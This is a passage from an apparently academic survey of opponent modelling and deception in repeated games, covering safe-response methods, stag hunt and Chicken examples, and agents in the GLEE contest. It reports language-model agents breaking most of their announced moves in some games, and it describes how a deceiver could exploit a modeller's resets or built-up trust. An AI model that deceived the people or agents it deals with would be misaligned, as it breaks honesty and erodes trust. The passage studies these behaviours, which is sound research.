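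Language models can do the same without special training. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026), an agent that negotiates repeatedly with the same counterpart gives a second language model the history and asks it to play the counterpart. The second model imitates the counterpart's average behaviour over the whole history, as if the counterpart never changed. If the counterpart concedes in 30 negotiations and then refuses in the next 10, the second model still concedes three-quarters of the time. The paper argues that the agent can still adapt to a changing counterpart, as no-regret learners do.

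When the imitating model's predictions of the counterpart's response are uncertain, they are biased in the agent's favour, which is the opposite of GSCU's rule. This encourages the agent to try ambitious offers and learn from the replies, but it also makes the agent most optimistic where it has the least evidence.

In the cooking game, Ma and colleagues replaced PACE's partner halfway through ten episodes without signalling the change to the program. When PACE detected a fall in its rewards, it cleared its record and began to explore again. Its success rate was 44%, compared with 55% when the partner stayed the same. A deceiver could exploit this reset by deliberately lowering PACE's rewards, which would erase everything the program had learned about the deceiver's real habits.

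The benchmark suite *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) includes a test that is closer to a bait-and-switch. In a repeated version of rock-paper-scissors, two players walk around collecting items that determine what they throw. Some opponents often change strategy after the first or second encounter, and the designers made sure that a player could not identify these opponents from their early behaviour. Another opponent always plays the best response to the player's previous choice. These opponents punish a player that trusts its first impressions, but they follow set rules and do not time their changes to hurt a particular modeller most.

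The published tests of GSCU, PACE and the methods that adapt in context do not appear to include an opponent trained to mislead the program it was playing. GSCU therefore relies on the bandit's bound for protection against such an opponent, and the programs without a conservative policy to fall back on lack that bound.

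## Defence in games where both sides can gain

In a zero-sum game, the opponent gains whatever the modeller loses, so selfish and spiteful opponents behave alike, and a conservative policy is a sensible reply to both. In a mixed-motive game, an opponent may have to hurt itself to hurt the modeller most, so worst-case play guards against behaviour that few opponents have reason to choose. *Super-Nash Performance* (2019) calls the worst-case criterion extremely pessimistic outside zero-sum games.

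### What worst-case play gives up

In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. The modeller's payoff comes first.

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Modeller hunts stag | 5, 5 | 0, 2 |
| Modeller hunts hare | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

Hunting hare guarantees the minimax value of 2 points a round. A player who always hunts hare for this guarantee earns 200 points over 100 rounds, while two players who always hunt stag earn 500 each. This caution protects the modeller from hunting stag while the partner hunts hare, but a partner who does that loses 3 points a round compared with hunting stag.

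A modeller that risks only the opponent's gifts never hunts stag here. A hare is worth 2 points whatever the partner does, so the modeller's fund stays at zero. If the fund starts at 0.2 points instead, the modeller can hunt stag with probability 0.1, because its expected loss is then at most 0.2. If the partner hunts stag, the modeller's expected payoff is 2.3 and the fund grows to 0.5. After two more rounds like this, the fund exceeds 3 and the modeller can hunt stag every time. It expects to earn about 494 points over 100 rounds with a willing partner, and to lose at most 0.2 with any other.

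*Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation* (2021) analyses this kind of plan and finds that the payoff lost by starting cautiously becomes negligible in a long match. However, the partner has to respond to a small chance of cooperation. In the first round of the example, a partner who hunts stag earns only half a point on average, while hunting hare would earn 2.

A learner can also fail to reach cooperation in the stag hunt by ignoring how its partner reacts. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) defines a form of regret for opponents that respond to the history of play. In the paper's experiments, minimising this regret could lead to more cooperative outcomes with higher payoffs in games such as the stag hunt.

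A selfish partner has no motive to deceive in this stag hunt, because both players do best by hunting stag together. Damer and Gini make the same point about cooperative games in general, and it fits the smaller deception bonus in random games that are not zero-sum. The harder cases are games where the players share some interests but one can still profit from misleading the other.

### Confidence in the prediction and a limit on losses

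Damer and Gini's method for such games is the Restricted Stackelberg Response with Safety. It assumes that the opponent follows the prediction with probability *w* and otherwise plays the best reply to the modeller's strategy. The modeller chooses the strategy that maximises

*w* × (payoff against the prediction) + (1 − *w*) × (payoff against the opponent's best reply),

provided that its expected payoff against every possible move is at least *V* − *r*. Here *V* is the minimax value and *r* is the loss the modeller will tolerate. The weight *w* deals with selfish opponents, and *r* deals with spiteful ones.

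The main example adds two moves, Spock and Lizard, to rock-paper-scissors. Each move beats two others and loses to two. A win is worth 1 point and a loss −1, but some pairs of different moves give both players an extra half point and the rest take half a point from both. The minimax value is zero. The table shows the modeller's average payoff when it predicts that the opponent will throw rock.

| Modeller's strategy | Prediction is right | Selfish opponent | Spiteful opponent |
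|---|---|---|---|
| All five moves equally | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spock 60%, scissors 40% | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.6 |
| Always Spock | 1.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

Against a modeller who always throws Spock, a selfish opponent throws paper and earns 1.5, while a spiteful one throws lizard, which earns only 0.5 but hurts the modeller more.

If *r* is 1.5, the method plays the 60–40 mix when *w* is below 0.6 and always throws Spock when *w* is above 0.6. Switching to Spock gains 0.8 if the prediction is right and loses 1.2 against a selfish opponent. Damer and Gini prove that the ratio of gain to loss at any such switching point is (1 − *w*)/*w*, which is 0.4/0.6 here. If *r* is zero, the modeller mixes all five moves equally, however confident it is.

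Rock and paper are equally good replies to the 60–40 mix, so the modeller averages 0.7 against a selfish opponent only if that opponent chooses rock. If the opponent chose paper, the modeller would average −0.1. Throwing scissors slightly more often makes rock the better reply and barely lowers the modeller's average.

The modeller learns *w* by comparing how well the prediction and a model of a selfish opponent explain past moves. The selfish model allows for imperfect replies, because otherwise an opponent could avoid recognition by always choosing its second-best move. For *r*, Damer and Gini use McCracken and Bowling's fund, which grows by the modeller's past gains plus an allowance that shrinks over time.

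In 100-game matches, the method took 10 to 20 games to recognise an opponent that knew its strategy and played the best reply to it. The method then earned more than the minimax value, while a method that considered only the worst case stayed at that value. The difference also appeared in the traveller's dilemma, where each player names a whole number from 1 to 10. Both receive the lower number in points, and if the numbers differ, the player who named the lower one gains an extra point and the other loses one. A player who considers only the worst case names 1. A player who commits to naming 10 earns at least 8 from a selfish opponent, whose best replies are 9 and 10.

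The modeller was slow to adapt to a third opponent, which watched for 50 games and then played the best response to what it had seen. By then, the modeller's success had raised both its confidence and the loss it would tolerate, so it kept playing the old strategy until its prediction adjusted to the change. A deceiver could produce the same effect on purpose. Damer and Gini have no performance guarantee for the way the modeller learns *w*.

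The limit on losses can also fail completely. Suppose the opponent has a punishing move that gives the modeller its worst possible payoff whatever the modeller does. Every strategy then has the same worst case, so the limit rules out none of them, and a method that relies on the limit alone will always play greedily.

### Safe equilibrium

*Safe Equilibrium*, by Ganzfried, proposes a solution for a modeller that has no prediction of its opponent's play. The opponent minimises the modeller's payoff with probability ε and plays a best response to the modeller's strategy with probability 1 − ε. The strategies form an ε-safe equilibrium if the modeller's strategy is also a best response to this mixture. Ganzfried proves that one exists for every ε in every finite game. Computing one is PPAD-hard, or at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium.

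In Ganzfried's version of Chicken, two drivers approach a single-lane bridge. If both swerve, both score 0. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 point and the other gains 1. If they crash, each loses 10. In the mixed Nash equilibrium, each driver swerves 90% of the time. This remains a safe equilibrium strategy while ε is at most 0.1. Above that, the modeller should always swerve, because going straight scores one point more than swerving if the opponent swerves, but nine points less if the opponent goes straight.

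If the modeller swerves every time, a selfish opponent replies by always going straight. The modeller then loses one point per game, compared with an average loss of 0.1 in the mixed equilibrium. A modest suspicion that the opponent is spiteful can therefore make the modeller easy for a selfish opponent to exploit.

Other games allow a compromise. In one example, a defender chooses which of three targets to protect. For ε up to 0.314, the Nash strategy of protecting them 31%, 47% and 22% of the time is safe. Between 0.314 and 0.569, the defender should protect them 44%, 37% and 19% of the time. From 0.569 upwards, it should use the worst-case strategy of 61%, 1% and 37%.

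A modeller that has a prediction of the opponent's play can use it in place of the spiteful part of the opponent. This extends the restricted Nash response to mixed-motive games and to games with more than two players. The modeller still has to choose ε. The theory covers only a single game, so it does not describe how a deceiver might manipulate that choice over a long match.

### Cautious agents and sincere partners

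Suspicion can also make a modeller misunderstand a partner who is not deceiving it. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) simulates this in the twelve-round ultimatum game described earlier. The cautious receiver has depth 2, so it expects a sender of depth 1 that pretends to be random so that the receiver will accept low offers.

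The caution worked against that deceiver. The receiver recognised the pretence and refused low offers, as if it would never accept less than 35% of the money, and these refusals persuaded the greedier sender to offer more.

When the sender was random, the cautious receiver needed five offers on average to recognise this, while a simpler receiver of depth 0 needed two. The delay mattered little, because the right reply to a random sender is to accept any sufficiently high offer anyway.

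The serious loss came against simple senders that start low and raise their offers only after a refusal. The depth-0 receiver could model these senders, so it refused until the offers reached a level it would accept, which could be half the money. The cautious receiver had no direct model of them. It treated the low offers as random and accepted them, because refusing a random sender gains nothing. The offers therefore stayed low, and the receiver never saw the evidence that a few refusals would have given it to correct its mistake.

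Alon and colleagues connect these results with paranoia, in which people see hostile intentions behind innocent behaviour. The most damaging error fits that description only loosely, because the receiver mistook a responsive partner for a random one and became too passive. When the simulated players acted more erratically, the cautious receiver mistook a random sender for a harmless strategic player with noisy behaviour. The receiver's suspicion of a trick therefore depended on the sender's behaviour looking intentional.

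Alon and colleagues suggest that the receiver avoid such misreadings by allowing for several depths at once, which takes more computation, or by reducing its own depth once a partner proves harmless.

### False alarms and missed deception

A modeller that suspects its partner has to compare what it would lose by trusting a deceiver with what it would lose by distrusting an honest partner. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. Suppose both players have cooperated so far and ten rounds remain. An honest partner will cooperate until the modeller defects and then defect for good, while a deceiver will defect in all ten rounds.

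| Modeller's choice | Total with an honest partner | Total with a deceiver |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate until the partner defects | 30 | 9 |
| Defect from now on | 14 | 10 |

The modeller loses 16 points from a false alarm and 1 point from missing a deception, so it should defect first only if it is more than 94% sure that its partner is a deceiver. If it could not see its partner's defections or its own payoffs until the end, it would keep cooperating with a deceiver and get nothing in return. It would then lose 10 points from missing a deception, and the threshold would fall to 62%.

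Suppose a detector catches 80% of deceivers before they defect but raises an alarm for 10% of honest partners. If one partner in 20 is a deceiver, only about 30% of the detector's alarms are correct. Acting on every alarm saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.04 points per match but loses 0.95 × 0.1 × 16 = 1.52 to false alarms. The detector is worthwhile only when more than two thirds of partners are deceivers, or more than a sixth if defections stay hidden.

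These figures leave out deterrence, although the threat of retaliation can keep a partner honest. They also assume a harsh response. A milder one, such as the fair outcome that DiGiovanni and Tewari's algorithm enforces, could make a false alarm much less harmful.

The share of deceivers is difficult to estimate. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five language models announced their moves before playing. The same model could be honest in one game and break nearly every announcement in another, so knowing which model a partner runs on is a poor basis for the estimate. Claude Opus 4.6 kept every announcement in a game that rewarded matching the group's lowest effort, but broke 61.9% of them in a game where one player had to volunteer to bear a cost. Llama 4 Maverick broke between 10.2% and 98.6% of its announcements, depending on the game.

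Breaking a promise can also be harmless. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, Llama agents usually announced that they would order the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one. They went back on 98.4% of their announcements, yet averaged 2.99 points each, compared with 2 at equilibrium. A detector that reacted to every broken announcement would have punished agents for cooperating.

Even successful deception may leave the victim better off than no agreement would. The rules of the Automated Negotiation League (2026), a contest that rewards agents for misleading each other's opponent models, give an example with a fruit basket. Anna likes cherries best and Bart likes bananas best. In an honest negotiation, each takes their favourite and they share the apples. If Anna pretends to want the bananas, she can present giving them up as a concession and keep all the apples. Bart loses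 his half of the apples but still gets the bananas, whereas without a deal he would have had no fruit.

### A cautious agent in the GLEE contest

In August 2026, agents faced these choices in live play in ACL's *GLEE Competition* (2026), where they bargained, negotiated and persuaded in text-based games against humans and other agents. *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (Arnold, 2026) describes an entry that finished 55th of 198 teams.

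In the persuasion game, a seller knows whether each product is good and advises the buyer, who knows only how often products are good and what happened in earlier rounds. Arnold's agent at first gave distrusted sellers another chance, because each product's quality is independent of the others'. But a seller's honesty tends to persist. In a sample of 102 live games, only 4.2% of second-chance purchases were good, compared with 76.3% of purchases from trusted sellers. Arnold removed the second chances, so the agent carried its distrust from round to round.

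The agent estimates the chance that a product is good as

(20*p* + *h*) / (20 + *n*),

where *p* is the known share of good products, *n* is the number it has bought and *h* is how many of those were good. It also requires an expected value 20% above the price. The formula is slow to lose trust as well as to gain it. If *p* is 0.5 and a seller provides ten good products, the estimate rises to 0.67. Five bad ones then lower it only to 0.57, so a deceiver could build a reputation and profit from it for several rounds.

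In bargaining, the agent estimates its opponent's patience as a discount factor, the share of a payoff's value that remains after one round of delay. One demand from an erratic opponent raised this estimate from 0.819 to 0.92 and led the agent to make a large concession. If the agent's own factor is 0.9, the higher estimate would reduce its share of the money under the standard formula from 69% to 47%.

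Arnold's remedy is to move only part of the way towards each new estimate. The first update moves a quarter of the way, so an offer that points to 0.92 raises the estimate to about 0.84. Later updates move further. Against a consistent, rational opponent, this cut the average error after three offers from 0.053 to 0.023. It also makes a single misleading offer less effective, but a deceiver can repeat the offer. In a game with hidden information, the agent counts an opponent's latest demand twice if the demands have stopped falling, which helps an impostor who is patient enough to hold out.

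Arnold tested the agent in simulation against 11 kinds of artificial opponent, with 400 games against each in the persuasion family. The trust model lowered the average score from 0.312 to 0.269. Arnold attributes this to a lack of aggressive deception in the simulations, and says the cautious approach protected the agent from deceptive opponents in live play. The second-chance purchases support part of this claim. But the trust model lowered the score against all 11 kinds of opponent, including one that bluffed about half of its bad products and one that recommended everything. Arnold also did not measure the trust model's separate effect in the live contest.

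In *How Far Can an Agent Push?*, Galat and Rizoiu (2026) measured how live buyers respond to deception. They randomly assigned selling agents to recommend only good products, every product, or something in between. When the seller recommended everything, buyers bought 78% of products in the first round but 46% by the sixth, the same share as from an honest seller.

Recommending every product lowered total sales by 6.7 percentage points in games where a buyer who bought everything would lose money on average. It raised sales from 61.3% to 80.7% in games where good products were common or valuable enough for such a buyer to at least break even. Buyers in those games still refused about a fifth of the products, although buying them would not have lost them money on average.
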